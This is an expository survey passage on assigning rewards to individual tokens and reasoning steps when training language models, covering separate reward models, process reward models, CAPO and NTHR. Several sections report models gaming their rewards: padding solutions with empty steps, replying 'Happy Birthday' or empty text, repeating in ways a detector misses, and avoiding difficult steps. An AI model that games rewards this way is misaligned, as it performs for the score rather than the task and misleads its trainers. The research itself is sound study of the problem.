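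The advantage was smaller for overall quality. Across 200 questions, workers preferred the answer from the model trained with separate rewards 61 times (30.5 percent) and the other model's answer 49 times (24.5 percent), a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment changed both the type of feedback and its placement, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Changing the weights

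Wu and colleagues varied the weight of the relevance reward and held the other two weights constant. The first two columns of results show the share of passages that the reward models classified as error-free.

| Weight on relevance | Relevant | Factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

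A stronger penalty on irrelevance made the language model drop background information, even when it was useful. The relevance model was right only 69.6 percent of the time, and all 20 of the mistakes examined concerned background information. It rarely marked direct answers as irrelevant, so answering directly was the safest way to avoid the penalty.

The factual score also fell, though part of the drop may come from how the score is calculated. More than 80 percent of the false statements that workers marked were in direct answers, while the background often came directly from the passages. If a model omits three true background sentences and keeps one false answer, its share of false sentences rises even though it makes no new errors.

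Removing a reward entirely had larger effects. Without the relevance reward, the average length rose from 102 to 179 as the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. Each reward therefore limited how the model could satisfy the others. A trainer who penalizes one kind of text has to consider what the remaining rewards encourage the model to write instead.

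### Dividing one score among tokens

Separate reward models need training data with errors marked. Chan and colleagues instead tried to get token-level rewards from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons. Such a model computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation at the current one. They took the last layer's weights at the point where the model produces its score, and gave each token a share of the score in proportion to its weight. If the score is −2 and "Sydney" has a quarter of the attention, it receives −0.5.

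They defended this with potential-based reward shaping, a method for adding intermediate rewards without changing which behavior is best. The trainer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to each prefix. The new reward at step t is

r'_t = r_t + Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)

Over a whole response, the potentials in the middle cancel, so the total is the original reward plus Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) sets Φ to zero at both points, so the total for a conversation stays the same. A policy that maximizes the new total therefore also maximizes the old one.

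*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that the argument requires a potential that is fixed and depends only on the current state. Chan and colleagues' potential is the final score times the attention on the tokens so far, and both depend on text the model has not yet written. Their conclusion about the best policy still holds when later rewards are not discounted, because the attention shares add up to one, so the total reward stays proportional to the original score.

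The problem arises because PPO credits a token only with rewards at that token or later. PPO does this because earlier rewards normally can't depend on a later choice, but with attention shares they can. For example, suppose an answer consists of "It's" and a city, with invented scores of 1 for Canberra and 0.5 for Sydney, and the reward model's attention concentrates on the city only when the city is wrong.

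| Answer | Score | Attention on the city | Reward at the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's Canberra | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| It's Sydney | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The totals still favor Canberra, but the reward at "Sydney" is larger, so PPO raises its probability. The result also depends on where the scores' zero is set, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from both scores leaves the comparison between the answers unchanged, but the rewards at the city become 0 for Canberra and −0.45 for Sydney, which is the right order. A fixed potential avoids the problem because it subtracts the same amount from the city's reward whichever city the model writes. Chan and colleagues' method can also keep part of the score at the final token. If it keeps half there, Canberra gets 0.55 and Sydney 0.475.

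The theorem also holds for useless divisions of the reward. A potential that put all the reward on commas would leave the best policy unchanged, and so would one that reproduced every error of the reward model. In practice, training stops long before it reaches the best policy, so the placement of the reward affects the resulting policy.

Attention shares helped in Chan and colleagues' experiments. With them, a small model learning to write positive film reviews reached the highest reward of ordinary training in less than half as many steps. In a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average reward during training was 5.78 with the whole score at the end, 6.44 with the score divided equally among all tokens, and 6.55 with attention shares. Most of the gain in that task therefore came from spreading the reward, and little came from finding the important words. On film reviews,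 equal division did worse than leaving the score at the end.

Chan and colleagues also note that each token's share has the same sign as the score. In the answer about boiling water, a negative score penalizes the correct explanation along with the false sentence. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides a score first among sentences and then among tokens, which targets the score more narrowly but doesn't solve this problem. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) divides several rewards separately before adding them up, so a token can receive a positive share of one reward and a negative share of another.

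### Scoring unfinished text

An alternative is to score the response after every token and use the changes in score as token rewards. With ordinary reward models, these changes are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested whether several such models could pick the better of two responses from their first halves. They were right 48 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 to 94 percent on complete responses. Their training had used only the score at the last token.

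Nikulkov trained the score of a prefix to equal the expected score of the finished response. One added loss penalizes the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final one, and another penalizes jumps between neighboring tokens. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1 to 88.9 percent, while accuracy on complete ones stayed about the same. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on half-finished responses rose only from 52.3 to 57.6 percent.

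The change in score from one token to the next can be positive or negative, so it can separate good and bad parts of a response. In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The score falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. On a test of finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, a version of the model trained on mathematics scored 44.9 out of 100, compared with 24.7 for attention shares and 78.3 for a model trained on labels for each step.

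These scores also meet the condition for shaping if the reward model stays frozen, because they depend only on the prefix. But they estimate how a response will turn out, which can differ from the quality of the text so far. A sound opening gets a low score if responses that begin the same way usually go wrong.

In Nikulkov's work, better token scores haven't yet improved the trained models. He used the new reward model mainly to replace PPO's value model, which cut peak memory by 27 percent in one setup. In a related setup, a language model judged the resulting chatbot better than the ordinary one in 33.7 percent of comparisons and worse in 34.3 percent.

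### Using the reward model's gradients

Token scores can also come from the gradient of a reward model, which estimates how the model's output would change if a token's numerical representation moved slightly toward that of another token. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the size of this estimated change to divide the reward for a reasoning step among its tokens. Using the size alone worked better than rewarding tokens that raise the reward model's output and penalizing those that lower it, even though the second method seems more precise.

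In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also consider what the model would write instead. For each token, they estimate whether GRPO's planned update would raise or lower the reward once the softmax redistributes the probability. They then adjust the size of the update, up to four times the average, without changing its sign.

In the example of Australia's capital, suppose the model starts from the same probabilities as before, with Sydney at 0.60 and Perth at 0.02, and only Canberra earns a reward, of 1. By Hu and colleagues' formula, a small penalty step on Sydney raises the expected reward by 0.018 per unit step. The same step on Perth lowers it by 0.029, because most of the freed probability goes to Sydney. Their method would therefore penalize Sydney more than Perth, although both answers are wrong.

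The experiment compared several methods on Qwen3-14B, all starting from the same lightly trained base model. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of responses that a judge preferred to a reference response.

| Training | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.4 |
| Size of the gradient effect | 36.4 |
| Changes in an ordinary reward model's score | 13.2 |
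| Hu and colleagues' method | 49.6 |
| The same weights, shuffled among tokens | 32.6 |
| The same method without direction | 1.5 |

Shuffling the weights among tokens gave a worse result than weighting all tokens equally. Without direction, the method gave large weights to influential tokens even where the update would lower the reward, and the model ended up worse than before training. The poor result for changes in the score is consistent with Nikulkov's finding that these changes are mostly noise. The gain from Hu and colleagues' method was much smaller for a model that had already been instruction-trained, with 73.7 percent against 72.8 percent for GRPO.

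### From written critiques to spans

People also explain what is wrong with a response, and a single score discards that explanation. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned critiques into token rewards. GPT-4o first reasoned about a response, then wrote a critique and quoted the good and bad phrases that supported it. Tokens in good phrases received +1, those in bad phrases −1, and all others 0. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learned to produce both the critique and the phrases, and PPO trained the policy on the rewards derived from those phrases.

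Text2Grad outperformed PPO with a single score in all three areas tested. For code, it solved an average of 66.1 percent of problems, compared with 62.5 percent for PPO. Without the reasoning before the marks, the average fell to 59.2 percent, below the 61.1 percent of the model before this training. The version without reasoning found 78 percent of the bad tokens, compared with 71 percent with reasoning, but only 75 percent of the tokens it penalized were correct targets, compared with 84 percent. These false marks matter because they train the model against good tokens, whereas a missed error only leaves a bad token unpenalized.

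The researchers also compared ways of placing rewards in summaries of Reddit posts. ROUGE-L and BLEU both measure overlap with human summaries.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.195 | 0.032 |
| One score per summary | 0.262 | 0.075 |
| Labels on about 70% of tokens | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| Spans, with most weight on nouns and verbs | 0.237 | 0.059 |
| Spans, with most weight on early tokens | 0.253 | 0.068 |
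| Spans from human feedback | 0.286 | 0.091 |
| Spans from GPT-4o with reasoning | 0.291 | 0.094 |

Labeling about 70 percent of the tokens gave far more detailed feedback than one score per summary, but much worse results. Most of these labels fell on verbs and function words such as "the" and "of". The spans covered only about 30 percent of the tokens.

Random labels on function words may have harmed the informative words before them more than the function words themselves. A policy-gradient step barely changes the probability of a word that grammar makes almost certain, but PPO adds the labels of later tokens to each token's advantage. If 70 percent of tokens had random labels of +1 or −1, and each label shrank by 5 percent for every token it was carried back, the later labels would add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5, compared with 1 for the token's own label. An informative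 word would then gain or lose probability mostly because of the labels on the words after it.

In translation, random marking errors partly canceled out. The Reddit labels were systematically concentrated on certain kinds of words, which would make cancellation less likely. It is unclear from the comparison whether the number of labels or their poor placement did more harm.

Weighting nouns and verbs most heavily within a span also did worse than equal weights, so grammar did not help assign blame. The comparison is flawed, though, because the weighted versions also reduced the total reward. For example, giving the first token full weight and the last a tenth cuts a span's reward by 45 percent, which weakens it relative to the KL penalty.

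Even well-chosen spans can penalize harmless words. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out an author's worry about rejection, and the phrases marked as bad are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The critique includes no claim that either phrase is false, but GPT-4o's instructions let it mark a phrase as bad if something more important could replace it. A model could learn from this to include the worry, or merely to stop mentioning editors.

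### Meaning and wording

A reward model that processes whole sentences can penalize a false statement however it is phrased. Learned rewards therefore have an advantage over lists of forbidden words on the second check, which is whether the same fault also becomes less common when worded differently. In Wu and colleagues' study, workers checked the content of the sentences against the passages and found fewer false statements in answers to new questions.

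None of these experiments tested whether the model still used penalized words where they were appropriate. Hu and colleagues show two words that received especially strong penalties: "Google", in an answer that guessed a search engine from insufficient clues, and "water", in an answer that listed "tap water" as a feature of the Amazon rainforest. Both penalties make sense in context. One could test whether the model had learned to avoid the words by asking it which company makes Android, or what falls as rain.

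In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the reward weights determined whether the model replaced penalized text with background information or short answers. In the Reddit experiment, Text2Grad lowered the summaries' perplexity from 44.1 before reinforcement learning to 25.4, well below the 37.4 of human summaries, which means the new wording was more predictable than what people write. Training with one score per summary similarly lowered perplexity to 28.5, so narrower rewards did not prevent this change in the rest of the text.

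## Penalizing wrong steps in mathematical reasoning

Workers who marked errors in ordinary answers often disagreed about where an error began. Credit assignment is easier to test in mathematics, because a written solution consists of separate steps, most of them are clearly right or wrong, and a program can check the final answer. Trainers can therefore compare penalizing wrong steps with penalizing wrong final answers.

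A process reward model is a network that scores each reasoning step by predicting whether it is correct. An outcome reward model instead predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators labeled 1,560 solutions by looking for the first major mistake in each, meaning a step that states something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect.

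The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions that contain a wrong step even though the answer is right. In one example, when working out how many face masks a man uses in two days, the model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and gets the correct answer of 12.

For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

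| Training | Picked by | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, then steps the process model chose | Process model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

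Training on answers alone gave nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but much worse reasoning. The differences in trace error between the last three rows are small enough that they could be noise, so the outcome model was about as useful as the process model. The outcome model's predictions agreed with the step labels 85 percent of the time, but with its own training labels, which concerned only the final answer, 77 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that a network can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

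The training in the last row didn't penalize anything. At each point in a solution, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and the process model chose the best one. The trainers had the model imitate the chosen steps, so bad steps were left out of the training data.

### Labels up to the first error

At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. Their annotators labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. They marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to check and made progress toward the solution, neutral if it only failed to make progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step.

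Stopping at the first mistake kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, because both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake and the step labels add only its location. It also limited the annotators' work, since an annotator without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the position of the first error as the standard training data for process reward models and gives another reason for the rule, which is that "correct" becomes ambiguous after an error. If a student miscalculates 12 as 10 and then writes "10 plus 7 is 17", the second step is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

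Lightman and colleagues used these scores to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. That model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process reward model picked the one whose steps were most likely to be all correct, calculated by multiplying each step's probability of being correct. The chosen answer was right 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model's choices were right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

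Selecting solutions with a reward model puts much less pressure on it than training against it does. Picking the best of 1,860 samples can make any given solution at most 1,860 times as likely as before. If the model would write a particular nonsensical solution once in a trillion attempts, it will almost never appear among the samples, however highly the reward model would score it. Training has no such limit, because each update moves the model toward text that scored well, and the next samples come from the updated model.

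In an early phase, the labeling project had already run into the problem this causes. Annotators built solutions by choosing among candidate steps, and they often got stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps, which were reasonable but barely advanced the solution. The treatment of neutral steps hardly mattered for selecting solutions. The researchers counted neutral steps as either good or bad and scored each solution by either the product of its step scores or the lowest one. Accuracy stayed between 77.4 and 78.2 percent in all four combinations.

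### Earning reward with empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used step scores as training rewards. They labeled steps automatically by having a 7-billion-parameter model try to finish the solution eight times from each step. A step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. An empty remark after a sound beginning counts as correct by this rule, because the model can still reach the right answer from there.

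They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO. A right answer earned 5 points, and each step added its own score of up to 1, so six empty steps scoring 0.95 each earned more than a right answer. In one example, when asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model kept writing steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, until its total reached 146.42. Late in such solutions, a step could be a single word or an emoji.

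| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| With clipping | 30.3% |
| With differences | 30.7% |
| With clipping and differences | 31.4% |

The 11.2 percent figure is the accuracy after one pass over the data, and accuracy fell further with later passes. The other trained models had five passes.

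Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can lose reward but can't earn any. The second remedy gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. From any step onward, these differences add up to that step's score alone, so the model gains nothing by adding more steps. Together, the two remedies prevented the damage, but the step scores improved results by less than one point over training on right answers.

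A constant penalty per step was less reliable. When Gao and colleagues inserted repeated steps into correct solutions, the padded version could still get a higher total score than the original.

Two papers describe how models trained with step-level feedback can write steps that add nothing to the reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a detector penalized each sentence of a model's reasoning that the source text did not support. The model responded by writing correct sentences that added no information, so the researchers also penalized reasoning that kept returning to the same earlier sentence. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit, and deducts 0.3 from solutions that go in circles without reaching the exact answer.

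### Adding scores or taking the worst

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the usual practice in reinforcement learning of crediting each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. They propose crediting each step with the lowest reward from that step onward, and giving no credit or blame to steps after the worst one.

Take the problem "What is 15 percent of 80, plus 7?", with made-up scores for a solution that goes wrong in the third step:

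| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent is 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Multiply 80 by 0.15 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| That gives 10 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 10 plus 7 is 17 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Under the sum rule, the solution earns 0.8 despite its wrong answer. If the model adds three empty remarks at the start, each scoring 0.9, the total rises to 3.5. Under the worst-step rule, the total is −0.6 with or without the remarks.

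The worst-step rule is less precise in another respect, because it gives the two sound steps at the start the same −0.6 as the miscalculation. Cheng and colleagues justify this by pointing out that earlier steps led the model to the worst one. Those steps get better credit in other solutions that begin the same way and avoid the mistake, which can offset the penalty across many samples.

In practice, they use a smooth version of the rule. It multiplies each step's score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), then adds up the results as usual. The weights add up to one, and with a small T, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. They illustrate both rules with a real solution from training that has three introductory steps followed by a flawed calculation. The introductory steps get credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 under the sum rule, and −0.14, −0.19 and −0.23 under the smooth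 rule with T equal to 1. The sum rule therefore makes introductions more likely and calculations less likely, and the model trained with it learned to discuss the problem without solving it.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a process reward model trained on the labels from Lightman and colleagues. With the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score over five tests was about 30 percent, well below its starting score. With the worst-step rule, the model matched the results of training on checked answers in about 30 percent as many training steps.

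| Training | Average of five tests | Average without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Checked answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Worst-step scores only | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Worst-step scores, and checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Each trained model's result comes from the best version saved during training. Nearly all of the lead for the combination in the last row comes from one competition, AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5 percent and the other two trained models each scored 60 percent. On the other four tests, the three training methods performed about equally well.

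The checked answers made training more stable. Without them, the model began to exploit the worst-step rule too, at about training step 270. Its replies were "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or empty. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it didn't penalize a polite first line, because it had no information about whether a solution would follow. The researchers caused an avoidable problem when they subtracted the average reward per step from each response. This penalized solutions with more steps, so the model wrote everything as one very long step.

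In a run with doubled step rewards, the answer checker accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions because they ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then withheld the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the model began repeating itself in ways the detector missed.

### A critic that marks wrong steps

In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained process reward model with a general-purpose language model of at least 70 billion parameters. This critic receives the correct answer and lists the wrong steps in a solution. It usually makes four lists, which the researchers combine by a vote. They instruct it to judge each step on its own, so in the example above it should mark "That gives 10" but not "10 plus 7 is 17". It can therefore mark separate errors later in the solution, which labeling up to the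 first error can't do.

Every token gets a reward of

C × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − P × (1 if the token is in a wrong step, otherwise 0)

Xie and colleagues set the outcome weight C to 2 and the process weight P to 1. A token in a right answer gets +2, or +1 if its step is wrong. A token in a wrong answer gets 0, or −1 if its step is wrong.

As in GRPO, training subtracts the group's average reward from each token's reward. The average covers all tokens of all solutions to the problem. If most solutions are right and the average is 1.5, a wrong step in a right answer has a negative advantage and becomes less likely. If the average is 0.5, the same step becomes more likely. When every solution fails, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal because all rewards are equal. In *CAPO*, steps in those solutions that are not marked as wrong score above the average, so they become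 more likely even though none of them led to a correct answer.

With a high process weight, responses got longer and the average reward per token rose, but accuracy fell. The researchers say the model learned to write "long, simple, but correct steps".

The reward formula helps to explain this. Suppose a problem requires a substitution that the model gets right with probability q, and the answer is right exactly when the substitution is. The tokens of that step get C if it succeeds and −P if it fails. If the model makes a harmless remark instead, it fails the problem, but the remark gets 0. The substitution has the higher expected reward only if

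q > P / (C + P)

The table shows this break-even probability next to accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with C equal to 2.

| Process weight P | Break-even probability | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 47.8% | 17.6% | 22.5% | 29.3% |
| 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 19.1% | 23.9% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 51.1% | 17.5% | 19.9% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 46.8% | 15.1% | 16.6% | 26.2% |

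The averages here are calculated from the three scores in each row and are higher than those printed in the paper. At a process weight of 5, a step that fails one time in three is no longer worth attempting, whereas any chance of success would be worth taking if the reward depended only on the final answer. Accuracy dropped most on the two harder tests, which probably require more of these risky steps.

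For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, *CAPO* raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 31.3 to 34.8 percent. GRPO was a weak baseline here, because training with it left the average essentially unchanged at 31.2 percent.

*H²R* (2026) removes the extra penalty for failure. It rewards good reasoning only if the final answer is right, and a failed solution gets zero regardless of its steps. The break-even probability is therefore zero, as with rewards for answers alone. Without this rule, 34.2 percent of wrong solutions received high scores for their reasoning. A model can imitate sound reasoning by copying the claim it is supposed to prove and padding it with invalid steps. Allowing partial credit for wrong answers lowered accuracy from about 45.7 to 41.3 percent, and adding the two scores together lowered it to 39.1 percent. These percentages are consistent with a test of 46 problems,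 on which the drops would be two and three problems. The rule gives no information about problems the model never solves, where step labels could help most.

### Whether step labels are necessary

Step labels are expensive to collect. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked whether a learner needs them in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They compared two datasets of the same solutions, one with a reward for each step and one with only the total. For the second dataset, their method looks for a function that assigns rewards to steps so that each solution's rewards add up to its known total, then trains on these estimated rewards.

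They proved that, with high probability, the resulting error in judging any policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. C, the coverage coefficient, is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a certain step in a certain situation and how often the data contains it. Learning from step labels depends on coverage in the same way. Doing without the labels therefore costs at most a factor that is polynomial in H, where one might have feared exponential growth. By this bound, solutions with ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as much data.

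The proof assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data covers the situations the policy will reach. It also depends on different solutions passing through the same situation. Similarly, if drivers know only their total travel times but many of their routes cross at one intersection, comparing the totals shows which roads before and after it are slow.

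Text has no such intersections, because when each token is an action, the situation is the entire prefix. Two solutions that differ in their first word therefore never reach the same situation again. As Jia and colleagues note, coverage of single steps then becomes coverage of whole texts. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 10 percent more likely than the old policy did, the ratio of the new probability to the old for the whole text is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee may be too weak to be useful for long solutions.

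It also concerns only the total reward. A learner could reach a high total with solutions like the one about face masks, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Someone who needs sound reasoning still needs information about the steps.

A second result is directly relevant to empty steps. Suppose a trainer can estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from any point in a solution, for instance by having a model finish it many times. The change in this chance over a step is the step's advantage. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage works as a step reward, because maximizing the total change is the same as maximizing the original reward. They also proved that using the chance itself as the reward can lead to a worse policy.

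For example, a solution might start with a 50 percent chance of success. The model makes an empty remark, which leaves the chance at 50 percent, and then a clever substitution, which raises it to 90 percent. If each step is rewarded with the chance of success after it, the remark gets 0.5 and the substitution 0.9. Rewarding the change in that chance instead gives the remark 0 and the substitution 0.4. It also values risky steps correctly, since a step is worth trying whenever it raises the chance of a right answer.

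### Learning mathematics or avoiding risk

In mathematics, the counterpart of a lexical aversion is avoiding a kind of step because it often goes wrong. A model that makes errors when factoring could reduce its number of wrong steps either by learning to factor better or by no longer factoring.

The clearest case of avoidance is the model trained with the sum rule, which stopped calculating altogether. The high process weight in *CAPO* had a similar but milder effect. In both cases, the model replaced the penalized steps with text that was hard to fault. Longer responses aren't enough to show that this happened, because responses also got longer at the moderate *CAPO* weights, where accuracy on new problems rose. Avoiding difficult steps can't by itself explain that rise, though the gains were small and also reflect the reward for right answers.

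Uesato and colleagues provided better evidence about the reasoning itself, because people checked the steps in solutions to new problems. But their process-based training taught the model to imitate good steps and did not penalize bad ones, so its low rate of reasoning errors doesn't show what effect a penalty would have had. The later experiments with penalties mostly report final-answer accuracy, which counts a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

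None of these experiments measured whether the model still used a type of step where it was appropriate after training. One could choose problems that require factoring and count how often the model attempts to factor before and after training, and how often those attempts succeed. Fewer attempts with the same success rate would indicate that the model had learned to avoid factoring, while a higher success rate over the same number of attempts would indicate that it had learned to factor more accurately.

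The reward model needs a similar test, since training can't distinguish good steps from bad ones any better than its scores do. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) proposes that a score should stay the same when someone rewords a step and fall substantially when someone breaks its logic. A reward model that fails the first criterion would train the language model to favor certain phrasings, regardless of the quality of the mathematics.

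Abilities outside mathematics changed little in the one experiment that tested them thoroughly. On three general reasoning tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.3 percent before training with *CAPO* and 40.8 percent after.

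## Dividing the penalty for a wrong answer among its tokens

Step labels locate the error in a solution, but someone has to produce them. Much reinforcement learning on reasoning problems checks only the final answer. The usual method, GRPO, gives every token of a wrong answer the same negative advantage, including the tokens in its correct steps. Experimental results differ on how much harm this does, and several recent methods are designed to target the penalty more precisely without step labels.

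### One wrong answer among four

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, discuss a problem that asks, in effect, how many odd prime numbers there are below 30. The correct answer is 9. Suppose a model answers four times and is right three times. GRPO then works as follows:

1. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and the wrong answer a reward of 0.
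2. The average reward is 0.75, so each right answer is 0.25 above it and the wrong answer is 0.75 below it.
3. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, gives an advantage of +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one.
4. Training raises or lowers the probability of every token according to the advantage of the answer it belongs to.

In the paper's example of a wrong answer, the model correctly lists all ten primes below 30. It then lists the odd numbers but stops at 27, so it misses 29 when it looks for numbers on both lists, and it counts eight. The error is the closing bracket after 27, but the tokens in the correct list of primes get the same penalty, −1.73.

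This doesn't necessarily make the list of primes less likely. The three right answers contain it too, and their advantages add up to +1.73. If all four answers were identical up to the end of that list, the updates to its probability would cancel exactly. Over many samples, a step loses probability only if it leads to right answers less often than its alternatives do, so uniform penalties change probabilities in a sensible direction on average. But a group contains only a few answers, and they rarely share their exact wording. The wrong answer begins its list with "First, let's list the prime numbers", and the right one with "Step 1". When the prefixes differ, rewards and penalties can offset each other only through the model's shared parameters.

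If a share p of the answers is right, each wrong answer gets an advantage of

−√(p / (1 − p))

The penalty is therefore largest on questions that the model usually gets right. When seven of eight answers are right, the penalty for the wrong one is −2.65. Wrong answers to these questions probably also contain more correct reasoning than usual.

### When right answers lose probability

Deng and colleagues measured how much one GRPO update changes the log-probability of right answers. They had three small models answer each mathematics question eight times, and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. They started again from the original model for each question, so that each measurement reflected a single update.

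The update was meant to make right answers more likely, but it barely raised the likelihood of some and lowered that of others. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they repeated the update without the penalties, the likelihood of many right answers rose several times as much. For one model, though, some right answers gained less without the penalties, so the penalties had helped them. The smallest gains occurred on questions where the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in a format the checker rejected.

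The explanation extends the last-layer calculation for a single token to pairs of answers. A penalty with an advantage of −1 on a token in the wrong answer changes the log-probability of a token in a right answer by

−η × (h · h′) × (e · e′)

Here h and h′ are the hidden embeddings of the two prefixes, and e and e′ are the two prediction errors. A prediction error has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token that comes next in the answer is 1 minus its predicted probability, and the entry for every other token is the negative of its predicted probability.

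Suppose the two prefixes have an inner product of 1 and only two continuations are possible. If both answers include "29" in the list of primes, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 in both places, both errors are (0.5, −0.5) and their inner product is 0.5. The penalty on the wrong answer then lowers the log-probability of "29" in the right answer by 0.5η. If the model instead gives "29" a probability of 0.99 in both places, the inner product is only 0.0002 and the penalty has almost no effect on that log-probability.

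After 27 in the list of odd numbers, the right answer continues with "29", while the wrong answer closes the bracket. If the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.5, the errors for the two answers have opposite signs and their dot product is −0.5, so penalizing the bracket makes the right answer more likely. A penalty therefore helps where the two answers diverge, but does harm where they agree and the model is uncertain.

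### Sparing the correct steps

Deng and colleagues turn this into a method called negative token hidden reward (NTHR). For each token in a wrong answer, they add up (h · h′) × (e · e′) over all tokens of all right answers to the same question. A high total means that penalizing the token would lower the right answers' probability. If the total exceeds a threshold, they multiply the token's advantage by a factor below 1. They set the threshold by how strongly training on each right answer raises the probability of the others.

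In the primes example, the tokens with high totals included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". The method spares such tokens and leaves the full penalty on the rest, without having to identify the error. It needs at least one right answer in the group for comparison.

In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens increased the gain of the right answers on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. The researchers then trained several models fully and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AMC only 40, so one more right answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 points to the score. The last two columns leave out these two sets.

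| Model | GRPO, five tests | NTHR, five tests | GRPO, three larger tests | NTHR, three larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| The same, harder training problems | 37.8% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
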